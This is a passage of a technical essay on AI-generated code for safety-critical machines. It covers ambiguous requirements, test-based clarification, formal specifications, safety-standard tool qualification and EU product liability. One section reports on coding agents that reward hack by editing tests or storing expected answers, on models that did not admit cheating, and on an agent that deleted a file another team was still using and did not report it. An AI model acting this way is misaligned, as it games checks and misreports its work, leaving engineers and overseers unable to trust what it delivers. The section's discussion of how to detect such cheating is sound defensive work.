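Programs can also differ because one of them contains an implementation error, so disagreement does not prove that a requirement is ambiguous. Comparing programs from different models adds more noise. On Orchid's BigCodeBench tasks, 51% of program pairs from different models differed when the requirement was clear, and 57% differed when it was ambiguous.

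*BeSpec* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement to find the sentence missing from a specification. One example is a game in which a player may erase the number in position *i* of a list if that number is not divisible by *i* + 1. The program has to determine whether the player can erase the whole list.

The statement doesn't specify whether the remaining numbers shift up after each erasure. For the list 1, 3, the player can erase the 1 because it is not divisible by 2. If the 3 then shifts to position 1, the player can erase it for the same reason, and the answer is yes. If the 3 stays in position 2, the player can't erase it because it is divisible by 3, and the answer is no. The same ambiguity arises when a machine removes the first workpiece from a magazine.

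BeSpec works in several steps:

1. A model rewrites the problem as a list of separate clauses.
2. It predicts properties that a correct program should have, each linked to a clause.
3. It writes 20 candidate programs, which the system runs on test inputs.
4. Where a program's behaviour differs from a prediction, the system first checks whether the prediction was right.
5. If a missing or unclear clause caused the difference, the model repairs the clause and writes new programs.

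For the game, the method adds a clause stating that the remaining numbers move up. With this method, GPT-5 mini solved an average of 71% of the problems across six test settings, compared with 51% from a plain request and 65% with the best rival method. Some of the gain may come from having 20 programs to choose from.

BeSpec chooses between readings without human input. It first uses the sample answers, then the behavior of most of the programs that reproduce them, and finally a model's judgment. For the game, the two sample answers printed in the paper don't help, because both readings give "yes" for both. A contest problem has one official answer, which an experienced reader can often guess. For the factory that keeps its rainwater for firefighting, most programs might well empty the pit, and BeSpec would then write that choice into the specification.

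The disagreement would still be useful to an engineer because it comes with a specific input and two different outputs, which are easier to discuss than a general warning that a sentence is unclear. TiCoder, for instance, prompts users with questions about tests.

### From Python functions to machines

The exact percentages from short Python tasks are a poor guide to industrial requirements, which none of these studies used. But the general pattern seems likely to hold, because it recurs in larger projects with newer models. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 163 real requests for changes to existing software projects averaging about 270,000 lines of code. The agents used models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra and could not ask anyone questions. They succeeded in 31.5% of runs.

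For most combinations of agent and model, the most common cause of failure was an unstated requirement. One request, for example, described a program that removed spaces when importing files in one format, but didn't mention that imports in another format had to stay as they were. Zhou and colleagues assigned each failure to the earliest stage where something went wrong, which favours this cause over later programming mistakes.

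Industrial requirements are harder than Orchid's tasks in at least two ways. Each ambiguous version in Orchid has one deliberate ambiguity, while the UN's brake-light paragraph leaves a programmer with at least eight decisions to make. Orchid's functions also turn one input into one output, whereas a controller's output can depend on earlier inputs. For a controller, the *x* in the condition F₁(x) ≠ F₂(x) has to be a whole sequence of inputs, and there are far more sequences than a tester can try.

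Ambiguous requirements can also be easier to interpret in industrial projects. A model may have access to signal lists, existing programs and library blocks that show which reading is intended, whereas Orchid's tasks provide little more than a sentence and a function name.

The simulated users in these studies are probably more helpful than real ones, since they have the complete requirements and reply at once, but they still make mistakes. In *SWE-Clar*, a second model reviewed the simulated client's draft replies to 4,418 questions and sent back 561, about 300 of which were wrong. A real engineer who answers a question about a stop button may know the wiring but not why the pit has to stay full, and usually nobody reviews the reply before the model uses it to write the program.

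## Turning intent into statements that can be checked

When an engineer answers a model's question about a stop button, the answer applies only to that conversation. Unless someone turns it into a statement a tool can check, the next version of the program may violate it without anyone noticing. Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, uses the term *intent formalization* for automatically translating informal intent into checkable specifications, and argues that reliable AI-written code depends on this more than on better code generation.

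Such specifications range from a single test to a complete language. The levels in this table are Lahiri's, and the examples, for the rainwater pump, are invented:

| Level | Example | How a tool uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | With high water and the stop button pressed, the pump is off. | Runs the program on this input |
| Code contract | After every scan: `NOT (stop AND pump)` | Evaluates the condition while the program runs |
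| Logical contract | □(stop ⇒ ¬pump) | Tries to prove it for all inputs |
| Domain-specific language | A full description of the pump's behaviour in a notation made for pumps | Generates the program from it |

Latch, the program that ignored the stop button when the water was high, would fail the first three checks. The code contract would reveal the fault only when somebody pressed the button at high water, perhaps in the running plant. None of these three checks specifies whether the pump should empty the pit, but the full description would have to, because the generator builds the whole program from it.

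Lahiri suggests starting at the cheap end, with tests for the points where programs written from the same request are likely to differ.

### One question at a time

TiCoder, a system that Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) present in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, finds such points automatically:

1. The user describes a function in words.
2. A language model writes several programs and several tests. Each test pairs an input with an expected output.
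3. TiCoder runs every test on every program.
4. It picks the test that divides the programs most evenly and asks the user whether the expected output is right.
5. If the user says yes, it discards the programs that give a different output. If the user says no, it discards the programs that give this one. The user can also reply that the input should never occur, in which case it discards nothing.
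6. After a few rounds, it shows the remaining programs together with the tests that the user approved.

If *p* programs pass a test and *f* programs fail it, the test's score is

min(p, f) / max(p, f)

The score is 1 for an even split and 0 when all programs agree. In one example, a function has to recognise two lower-case words joined by an underscore, such as `aa_bb`. The model has written three programs, of which only C is correct:

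| Proposed test | A | B | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a capital letter at the start | passes | fails | fails | 1/2 |
| Accept three joined words | passes | passes | fails | 1/2 |
| Accept `aa_bb` | passes | passes | passes | 0 |

A user who rejects the second test eliminates both A and B. Without any answers from the user, TiCoder would rank A first, even though it is the worst program, because it passes the most tests. These include two wrong tests that the model wrote, which agree with A's mistakes.

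Fifteen people tried the system on three small Python tasks. For each task they had to find the one correct program among five, or decide that there was none. Without TiCoder they were right in 40% of cases, and when it proposed tests for them to accept or reject, they were right in 84%. Each figure comes from about 15 judgements, so both are rough. TiCoder had also removed one or two wrong programs beforehand, which left fewer to choose from. (Lahiri calls the participants professional developers, but the study lists six from industry and nine from academia.)

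In another version, users had to supply the expected output themselves. They were right in 64% of cases, which was not a statistically significant improvement on 40%. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the answer for the list 1, 2, 4, 6 is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed answer agreed with it, but half of those who had to fill in the answer wrote 3, and TiCoder then discarded the correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if it had been proposed.

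For the pump, a question like TiCoder's would be "The water reaches the upper sensor and then drops just below it. Should the pump still be running?" An operator can answer it, and the answer separates Follow from Latch. But if every program the model wrote ignored the stop button, all tests of the button would score 0, and TiCoder would present them last or not at all.

### Testing a specification

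A specification that goes beyond single tests must itself be checked. A verifier can't do this, because it accepts even a specification that every output satisfies (*Spec-Harness*, 2026). In *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, Lahiri (2024) instead checks the specification against a set *T* of tests, without needing a program. Each test is a pair (*i*, *o*) of an input and a correct output, and φ(*i*, *o*) means that the specification φ accepts *o* for *i*.

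- The specification is *sound* with respect to *T* if φ(*i*, *o*) is true for every pair in *T*. It then rejects none of the correct outputs.
- To measure how *complete* it is, a tool replaces the correct outputs with altered ones *o′*, which gives a set *M* of wrong pairs. Completeness is the share of *M* that the specification rejects:

completeness = |{(i, o′) ∈ M : φ(i, o′) is false}| / |M|

An unsound specification is too strict, and an incomplete one is too loose. (Some researchers use the two words the other way round.)

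GPT-4's specification for the elements that two lists share shows how this works. With *a* and *b* as the lists and *r* as the result, its main condition is that, for every *x*,

x ∈ r ⇒ (x ∈ a ∧ x ∈ b)

A second condition forbids repeats. For the lists 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10, the correct result is 4, 5.

| Result | Verdict of the specification |
|---|---|
| 4, 5 | Accepted, correctly |
| 6 | Rejected, because 6 is only in the first list |
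| 4, 5, 9 | Rejected, because 9 is in neither list |
| 4 | Accepted, although 5 is missing |
| 5 | Accepted, although 4 is missing |
| (empty) | Accepted, although both are missing |

The empty list passes because ⇒ only restricts elements in the result, and an empty list has none. Replacing ⇒ with ⇔ also requires every shared element to be in the result, so the last three rows fail.

Lahiri's tool tries up to five alterations per test. The specification rejected three and accepted the two that dropped an element, so its completeness is 3/5, or 0.6. This score depends on which alterations the tool tries. Only two alterations can drop one element from 4, 5, so if the tool had added eight results with wrong extra elements instead of three, the same specification would have scored 0.8. An engineer would probably find the list of wrong outputs that a specification accepts more useful than the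 score.

The method would have exposed the bread slicer's loose start requirement, which contains the same one-way implication as the clause that permitted an always-on brake lamp. In a correct run, a cleaner shuts the guard and the motor stays off. If we change the run so that the motor starts, both of the slicer's formulas still accept it. The method reveals this only if someone includes that run in the tests.

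A failed check can also mean that the test is wrong. Some specifications that experts had rated strong failed the soundness check because of copying errors in the tests, one of which gave the cube of 5 as 25.

### Specifications written by models

A *postcondition* is a condition that must hold when a function ends. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023) tested whether postconditions written by models catch real bugs. GPT-4 and a smaller model, StarChat, wrote them for 840 Java functions involved in 525 past bugs, mostly from the comments that describe each function. A postcondition counted as catching a bug if it failed on the buggy version and passed all tests on the corrected one. Across all models and prompts, the postconditions caught 64 bugs, about one in eight. The best combination, GPT-4 with the buggy code in its prompt,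 caught 47.

One of the bugs was in a function that wraps text. Its comment stated the maximum number of characters per line, but the function made indented lines too long. GPT-4 wrote the postcondition that no line may exceed the maximum. The error was in the implementation, and the comment already stated the intent. If the comment had left out the limit, the model would have had much less information for writing the postcondition.

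The postconditions would also have raised many false alarms. In GPT-4's best set-up, 27% of individual postconditions did not compile, and another 34% failed on the corrected code. The researchers could filter these out because they had the corrected code, but an engineer looking for an unknown bug would not have it.

Newer models still have trouble writing correct specifications when the code they are given is wrong. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models contest problems and C programs, and had them write specifications in ACSL, the notation used at Scania. Each model wrote a specification that matched the requirement for only about a quarter of the 903 faulty programs. With GPT-5.5's specifications, 33 faulty programs passed the proof. In six of these the specification was too weak, and in 27 it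 had followed the faulty code.

A failed proof was not much better evidence, because proofs succeeded for only 126 of 500 *correct* programs when GPT-5.5 wrote the specifications. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning, so these figures may understate what the models can do.

### Describing the format instead of writing the program

At the far end of Lahiri's range, the specification replaces the program. 3D is a language for describing the layout of binary messages, and a tool turns each description into C code that provably accepts exactly the messages described. *3DGen* (Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 agents to translate the official documents for 20 network formats into 3D.

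The agents wrote a description, and the system ran it on test messages and sent any errors back to the agents. An automatic solver produced most of the test messages. The researchers used Wireshark, a program for analysing network traffic, to decide which messages were valid.

Nine of the 20 formats passed. For the other 11, the researchers concluded that the agents had followed the documents and that Wireshark's verdicts were wrong, usually because it was too lenient. For example, the document for the RTP format defines version 2, and the agents required a 2 in the version field, but Wireshark accepted other numbers. After the researchers corrected the verdicts by hand, all 20 formats passed. If the researchers had trusted Wireshark, the agents would have had to loosen a correct specification to pass.

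Eight formats had more than one description that passed the same tests, and for seven of these the solver found real differences between the descriptions. One description of ARP allowed extra data at the end of a message, which no test message covered. When two descriptions differ, the solver can produce a message that one accepts and the other rejects, which is the kind of example used in a TiCoder-style question.

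### The user as the only judge

The main objection to intent formalization is that only the user can say whether a specification is right. Lahiri accepts this and considers it the central difficulty. An engineer who can't read ACSL gains little from a proof, because it shows only that the code satisfies the ACSL specification, and the engineer can't tell whether that specification is right.

One answer is to write the specification in a form that users can read. Astrogator, Councilman and colleagues' system for Ansible, uses a formal language that resembles English. The user confirms a statement in this language, and a verifier checks the program against it. In tests on 21 tasks, the verifier verified correct programs in 83% of cases and identified incorrect ones in 92%. It compares programs only with the formal statement, so these figures don't measure how often a user would confirm a wrong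 statement. *FlowCheck* (2026) goes further and limits its language to what people can see and do in a web application, so that non-programmers can inspect the rules.

In response, Lahiri proposes using concrete examples, mutations (deliberately altered outputs, as in the shared-elements test) and cross-checks between documents. Examples are the easiest of these to judge, but half the people asked to complete the missing-number example got it wrong.

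Mutations work best when they resemble real mistakes. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested generated specifications on 581 contest problems, using tests that included inputs contestants had devised to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote faithful specifications for 78% of the problems, and other leading models did so for 51% to 58%. A language model used to judge the specifications missed 26% of the failures that the tests had caught. Factories could build similar tests from their own past near misses.

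Cross-checks need two versions produced independently by people or models. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) had one model turn the entry criteria of clinical trials, such as an age range, into a formal condition. A second model wrote a program to apply the criteria, and a verifier compared the two. When both models received the same list of extracted facts, 50 of 52 programs passed immediately because there was little left to disagree about. When each model read the original text separately, two copies of GPT-4.1-mini agreed in only 59% of cases, and a newer pair, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4 mini, agreed in 34%.

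Maji caused some of this disagreement by telling one model to follow the wording exactly and the other to infer implied limits. Each disagreement still points to a passage that a person should read. One program passed by calling the first model's condition, so the verifier was comparing the condition with itself.

All these methods make the user's job easier, but they still need a user who understands the reasons behind the requirements. An engineer who doesn't know why the rainwater pit has to stay full might approve a test that empties it, and the tool would then record the mistake as approved intent.

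### Proofs that never consult the user

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed FORGE, a system for safety-critical software, so that developers never have to read a formal specification. They tried it on a ground robot, an underwater vehicle and a robot that searches for chemical leaks. FORGE works in a loop:

1. A language model, here Claude Opus 4.8, writes a Java program from the requirements.
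2. FORGE extracts formal descriptions of the program's behaviour from the Java code.
3. Three verifiers check these descriptions, for example for states in which the controller gets stuck.
4. FORGE turns each failure into an instruction for the model, which corrects the program.

None of the 30 first drafts passed. In 15 runs the model received feedback from the verifiers, and all 15 ended with a fully verified program after two or three rounds. In another 15 runs it received only errors from compiling the code and extracting the descriptions, and every resulting program failed at least one verifier.

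However, the proofs cannot establish that the program meets its requirements, because FORGE derives the formal descriptions from the program and copies any misreading of a requirement into them. FORGE also records which code implements which requirement, but Wei and colleagues note that this catches missing implementations but not incorrect ones. The slicer program that starts the blade when a cleaner shuts the guard would probably pass, since it never gets stuck and matches the description derived from it.

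An early version of FORGE produced conditions that were just "true", which any program would satisfy. The researchers replaced them and added an audit for empty conditions, but the audit would not flag a condition that is merely too loose.

Spec-driven coding tools, such as GitHub's Spec Kit, organise the work around requirements in ordinary language, which engineers can read and correct. Lahiri grants that this makes code easier to trace to its requirements, but points out that no tool can check the code against such text. Catching mismatches therefore depends on people reading the requirements, and many of the users whom Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues interviewed read only parts of them.

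The difference between the two approaches may be shrinking. According to *AfterVibe* (2026), the team behind Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon, uses a model to derive tests from informal requirements. *AfterVibe* describes a system that writes a specification after the code is finished and accepts it if a model can regenerate equivalent code from it. Passing this check shows that the specification describes the code, including any mistakes.

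### When a check becomes a target

FORGE and many coding agents revise a program until it passes, which makes a loose check more dangerous. Suppose that each attempt is correct with probability *a*, wrong but good enough to pass with probability *b*, and otherwise rejected. After one attempt, the engineer has a wrong program that passed with probability *b*. If the agent keeps trying until a program passes, and the attempts are independent, the probability becomes

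b / (a + b)

With *a* = 30% and *b* = 10%, it rises from 10% to 25%. The engineer also no longer sees the rejected programs, which might have been a warning that the task was difficult.

Real attempts are not independent, because the agent uses the error messages from the last one. If the correct solution is hard to find and the check has a gap, the revisions may well produce an incorrect solution that passes. Repair can also make a specification less faithful. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 repair its specifications for faulty programs over three rounds, the share of faithful ones peaked after the first round and then fell. They suspect that further repairs moved some specifications towards the faulty code.

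Agents also sometimes cheat, which researchers call *reward hacking*. An agent might change a test, store the expected answers in the program or exploit a flaw in the scoring. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security firm Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

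These rates may not carry over to industrial code, but even a low one matters when a firm uses agents often. If an agent cheated in 0.8% of runs, the chance of at least one case in 100 independent runs would be

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ = 55%

Asking the agent is not a reliable way to find out. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

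An honest misreading can produce the same code as cheating. For example, a model may have written the slicer program that starts the blade as soon as the guard shuts because it misread the start requirement as allowing the motor to also run without a press of the button. But if the model's reasoning included the requirement that the blade wait for the button, and it submitted the shorter program because that one passed, it was cheating.

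It is not always clear whether an agent cheated or its task was underspecified. Faisal reports that in one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Cheating is a fair description if the agent had information that the file was in use; otherwise, the task was underspecified.

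To tell cheating from a misreading, engineers can look for edited tests or code that treats the test inputs specially. They can also change the numbers in the tests. A program with stored answers will usually fail the new tests, whereas one based on a misreading will apply the same misreading to the new numbers. Hidden tests and write-protected test files help against cheating, but if the hidden tests contain the misreading too, they do little against it and somebody has to correct the requirement.

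## Safety standards, tool approval and liability for AI-written code

So far, engineers have decided for themselves how thoroughly to check a generated program. When software can injure people, they must also follow safety standards, and their firm may have to pay if somebody gets hurt. The main standards are ISO 26262 for road vehicles, DO-178C for aircraft and IEC 61508 for industrial equipment. Wei and colleagues point out that all three require traceable evidence that software meets its safety requirements. Committees wrote the current editions before language models could program well, and the same rules apply whether a person or a model wrote the code.

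### From a hazard to a test

ISO 26262 starts with a hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways a function could malfunction and rate each hazard for severity (S1 to S3), how often the dangerous situation arises (E1 to E4), and how hard it is for people to avoid harm (C1 to C3). The ratings determine an *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL), from A to D, and higher levels require stricter methods. The standard uses a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A sum of 7 means A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

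For a truck whose brake lights stay dark, plausible ratings are S2 (severe injuries), E4 (trucks brake on every trip) and C2 (most drivers behind would notice the truck slowing in time):

2 + 4 + 2 = 8, which is ASIL B

Analysts commonly work through a list of prompts, such as "no function", "too late" and "active when it should not be". The last prompt would lead them to the brake lamp that never goes out, which the single formal clause in the Scania example allowed, and they would add a requirement that the lamp go out. Hazard analysis can therefore fix a specification that is too loose before any code is written, as long as somebody thinks of the hazard.

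Engineers must then be able to trace each safety goal down to the code and its tests. For Scania's module, one chain might look like this (only the software requirement is real):

- Hazard: the driver behind does not see that the truck is braking.
- Safety goal: the brake lights shall come on when the truck brakes.
- Software requirement: the lights should be enabled if the operational state is normal or a limited emergency and the supply voltage is not low.
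- Code: the lines that set `enabled`.
- Test: with a normal state and sufficient voltage, `enabled` is true.

The chain puts the voltage condition close to a goal that has no such exception, so a reviewer might ask why the two differ. A tool that only checks whether every item has a link would not detect the difference.

Under ISO 26262, safety requirements must also be unambiguous and complete, and firms must validate the safety goals in a real vehicle. For ASIL B and above, the standard "highly recommends" formal code inspection. Firms can use other methods but must justify them.

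However, ISO 26262 is about malfunctions. A related standard, ISO 21448, covers functions that are dangerous even when they work as designed, including those with an inadequate specification. It is mainly meant for functions that have to interpret the car's surroundings, such as emergency braking. If the brake lights of the Hyundai and Kia cars worked as specified, it isn't obvious that either standard would have required anyone to change the specification.

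### Rating a language model as a tool

ISO 26262 also covers how far a firm can trust its software tools. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* explains the two ratings that engineers assign. *Tool impact* is TI1 if they can argue that the tool cannot introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. *Tool error detection* is TD1 if they are highly confident that they would prevent or detect a wrong output, TD2 if they are moderately confident, and TD3 in all other cases.

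itemis' *Tool qualification* shows how the ratings combine into a *tool confidence level* (TCL):

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

At TCL1 the firm can use the tool without further work. At TCL2 and TCL3 it has to *qualify* the tool, which means producing evidence that the tool is reliable enough.

A language model that writes brake-light code is clearly TI2, so the result depends on what happens to the code afterwards. The standard doesn't define "high confidence" as a number, but an assessor might reason as follows:

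| What happens after the model writes the code | Plausible rating | Level |
|---|---|---|
| The code has to compile and pass a few quick tests | TD3 | TCL3 |
| Engineers inspect it and test every requirement | TD2, perhaps TD1 | TCL2 or TCL1 |
| They also prove it against a formal specification that people wrote | TD1 | TCL1 |
| A proof succeeds, but the same model wrote the specification and the tests | TD3 | TCL3 |

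The same model appears at every level because the rating applies to how a tool is used, a point Siemens makes about tools in general. Certifying the model alone would therefore do little to establish which rating applies.

Qualifying the model would be hard. ISO 26262 offers four methods: evidence from earlier use, an assessment of how the maker developed the tool, tests of the tool against its own requirements, and development under a safety standard. Makers replace their models every few months, so evidence from earlier use soon goes out of date. Testing is also difficult because the same request can produce different code the next day. Most firms would probably do better to aim for TCL1 by checking the output thoroughly.

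That shifts the burden of qualification to the checking tools. If a firm relies on Frama-C to catch the model's errors, Frama-C is a TI2 tool, because it could accept a faulty program. But it is far easier to qualify than the model, since each of its verdicts is either right or wrong.

The method also has a weakness that hardly mattered for older tools. It asks whether a tool can make errors, but not how often. Suppose that a later step catches 99% of faulty programs and accepts every correct one. If a conventional code generator is wrong once in 10,000 times, about one accepted program in a million is faulty. If a language model is right only 6% of the time, roughly the rate at which older models' programs for Scania's harder modules passed the proof, the faulty share of accepted programs is

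0.94 × 0.01 / (0.06 + 0.94 × 0.01) = 14%

Newer models are surely right more often, but a check that deserves "high confidence" when applied to a compiler's output may not deserve it when applied to a language model's output.

### What the later steps can catch

If we again treat the single clause as the whole specification, a brake-light program that keeps the lamps disabled in the limited emergency state has an implementation error. A program that leaves the lamps on permanently is also faulty, but the clause allows it.

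| Later step | What it compares the program with | Lamps disabled in the emergency state | Lamps always on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | The rules of C | Missed | Missed |
| MISRA check | A coding standard | Missed | Missed |
| Proof | The clause | Caught | Missed |
| Tests written from the clause | The clause | Caught, if they cover that state | Missed |
| Inspection by an engineer who knows trucks | The clause and the engineer's own knowledge | Probably caught | Probably caught |
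| Test drive with somebody watching from behind | What the observer expects | Caught only if someone sets up that state | Caught |

Checks based on the clause accept any behaviour the clause allows, so a firm could add more of them and still ship a truck whose brake lights never go out. It could also defend a TD1 rating, because the rating concerns tool malfunctions, and a model that picks one of the readings its instructions allow has not obviously malfunctioned. ISO 26262's method for assessing tools is not meant to find such faults. The standard relies on hazard analysis, requirement reviews and validation in a vehicle to find them, so these steps matter more when a model writes the code.

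### What aviation asks of requirements

DO-178C requires people to review the requirements, but it leaves validation mostly to ARP4754, a companion document about whole aircraft systems. Under DO-178C, reviewers check that the software's high-level requirements comply with the system requirements and are accurate, consistent and verifiable. To count as accurate, a requirement must be unambiguous and sufficiently detailed. For the two most critical of the five software levels, someone other than the author must check compliance and accuracy.

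The low-level requirements must be detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. If they are, a language model does not have to fill in missing details either.

DO-178C also covers *derived requirements*, which specify behaviour that does not follow from the requirements above them. Engineers must write each one down, give the reason for it and report it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. For example, if an aircraft's fuel pump had a requirement as short as the rainwater pump's, an engineer's decision to keep the pump off after a power cut would be a derived requirement. Many decisions of this kind end up in prompts, but none of the 18 practitioners interviewed by Ullrich and colleagues kept theirs.

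As another safeguard, engineers derive tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code the tests run. If some code never runs, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. Scania's own programs do things that aren't in their specification, and an aircraft maker would probably have to add requirements for these or remove the code. However, the measurement doesn't reveal missing behaviour. For example, tests from the slicer's two requirements run all of the one-line program that starts the blade when the guard closes, so the measurement finds no unexplained code.

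DO-178C treats tools much as ISO 26262 does. A firm must qualify a tool if it uses the tool to skip, reduce or automate a required step without verifying the output. A model whose code goes through all the usual reviews and tests needs no qualification, but then it reduces only the work of writing the code.

### Guidance from standards bodies and MISRA

The published standards give little guidance on language models as programming tools. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI inside vehicles, and ISO notes that it gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI. A presentation by ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical products, lists forthcoming standards. The draft of ISO 22440, on AI and functional safety, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. Aviation's ED-324/ARP6983 was due at the end of 2026, but it mainly concerns products that contain AI.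 A third edition of ISO 26262 is under way, and ISO lists its part on production and operation as a working draft.

MISRA's rules for C and C++ matter in both industries. DO-178C requires a coding standard, and *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (Umer, 2025) names MISRA C++ as an example. The tool vendor Parasoft advises firms using the 2025 edition of MISRA C to treat AI-generated code like human-written code and enforce full compliance.

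MISRA (2025) has separate guidelines for conventional code generators, which turn an *executable model*, typically a diagram that engineers can simulate, into source code. According to eeNews Europe's *MISRA C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C*, the 2025 edition moved its advice on such code into its own document. A manager at the tool supplier Perforce explained that some rules, such as those against confusing the letter O with a zero, make no sense for code that nobody reads or modifies.

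Unread code from a language model would literally fit that description. But engineers who don't read a conventional generator's output have usually examined and simulated the source diagram, which the generator translates the same way every time. They cannot simulate English requirements, and a language model may translate those differently on each run. So Parasoft's advice seems safer.

Models can learn to follow such rules better. *Reducing MISRA violations in LLM-generated code by 83%* reports that condensing the long rule texts cut violations by 83% in an experiment with four models and 26 C++ tasks. As the table above shows, a program can follow every MISRA rule and still leave the brake lights on.

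### Certifiers, vendors and a European project

Certifiers usually assess products in confidence, so it is unclear whether any has yet accepted or refused a vehicle or aircraft program because a language model wrote it. Their established method for tools follows the steps above. *ISO 26262 Certificates for Tools*, from the German certifier TÜV SÜD, describes classifying a tool by impact and error detection before choosing how to qualify it. That method does not rule out a language model, and a firm with strong later checks would have a reasonable case for using one.

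Vendors are already selling to such firms. In November 2026, AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* advertised GNAT Foundry, which combines AI-written code with formal proof in SPARK, a programming language designed for formal proof. The same month, the toolmaker TASKING argued in Electronic Design's *Agentic AI Workflows* (2026) for agents that speed up the verification of vehicle software under human supervision. Neither article is evidence that a certifier has approved the results.

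AI4SDV, a European research project, aims to speed up safety work as well as programming. idw's *Fraunhofer IESE Brings Safety Engineering to Trustworthy AI-Assisted Development of Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026) describes more than 50 partners building an open set of AI-assisted engineering tools. The long-term goal is for AI to support up to 80% of engineering tasks. The partners also want to cut errors in the first complete versions of functions by more than 30%.

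Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute, contributes the safety engineering. It is studying how AI can extract safety knowledge from standards, identify which safety arguments a change affects, and present its results so that engineers can review and correct them. Jan Reich, who heads the institute's safety department, sees little point in faster programming if the safety case arrives months later. These are aims, and their value will depend on what the partners count as an error. If they count only departures from the written requirements, they could reach the 30% without reducing the specification gap.

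### The EU's new product liability law

If a faulty program injures someone in the EU, its maker may have to pay compensation despite following every standard. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault, and explicitly counts software as a product.

The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original text covered products placed on the market *after* 9 December, while the old directive covers those placed on the market *before* that date, so neither would have covered a product placed on the market that day. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed the wording to "after 8 December".

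EU countries also have to adopt national laws by 9 December. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), but Austria's bill had still not reached parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Without a national law, an injured person generally cannot rely directly on a directive against a private firm, though courts should interpret existing law consistently with the directive where they can. Separately, members of the European Parliament were divided in October over whether to bring back additional liability rules for AI (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026).

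### A defect that follows a flawed requirement

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Its explanatory recitals add that the public's expectations count, and that makers must allow for foreseeable misuse, such as a machine user's lack of concentration.

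The maker's specification plays no part in this definition. If the bread slicer starts when a cleaner shuts the guard and injures a colleague, the maker could show the court a flawless proof that the program met both requirements. The proof would hardly help, because people expect a blade not to start by itself. To the injured person it makes no difference whether the fault was an implementation error or a specification gap. (The bakery could not use the directive to claim for lost production, since it compensates only natural persons.)

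The origin of a flawed requirement does matter for who pays:

| Where the flaw came from | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The maker's own requirements | The maker is liable |
| A carmaker's instructions to a software supplier | The carmaker is liable, and the supplier is not if it proves that the instructions caused the defect |
| A legal rule that left no choice | The maker is not liable if it proves that complying with the rule caused the defect |
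| A legal rule that allowed a safer choice | The maker is probably liable |

Brake lights illustrate the last two rows. The 2009 UN wording required the lamps to go out just before the car stopped, so a manufacturer that complied could have blamed the rule for a collision at that moment. Since 2023 the lamps may stay on. A manufacturer that still switches them off does so by choice, and approval under the rule would not excuse it.

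The supplier's defence is less clear when an instruction is ambiguous. Suppose a carmaker asks for lights that come on "upon release of the accelerator", and the supplier's language model writes code that turns them on only when the accelerator is completely released. The supplier would blame the instruction, and the carmaker would reply that a competent supplier would have asked what it meant. The supplier has to prove its defence, so it has good reason to record such questions and the answers.

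A maker can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available, although countries may restrict this defence. It would rarely apply to a misread requirement, because somebody who watched the machine would often have noticed the error. A maker cannot argue that the defect only arose later if it came with a software update under the maker's control. Issuing an improved version, as Hyundai did with its brake lights, does not by itself show that the old one was defective.

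The injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but courts can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, which could include requirements, test results and prompts. If the maker withholds evidence it has, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A firm that never stored its prompts may have none to withhold, but it would also struggle to show how its code was produced.

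The liability of the company behind the language model is uncertain. According to the recitals, providers of AI systems are manufacturers of those systems, but "the mere source code of software" is information and not a product. A model that wrote the code for a truck is not part of the truck. The injured person's simplest claim is against the truck maker, which cannot exclude its liability by contract.

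### Whether people still have to read the code

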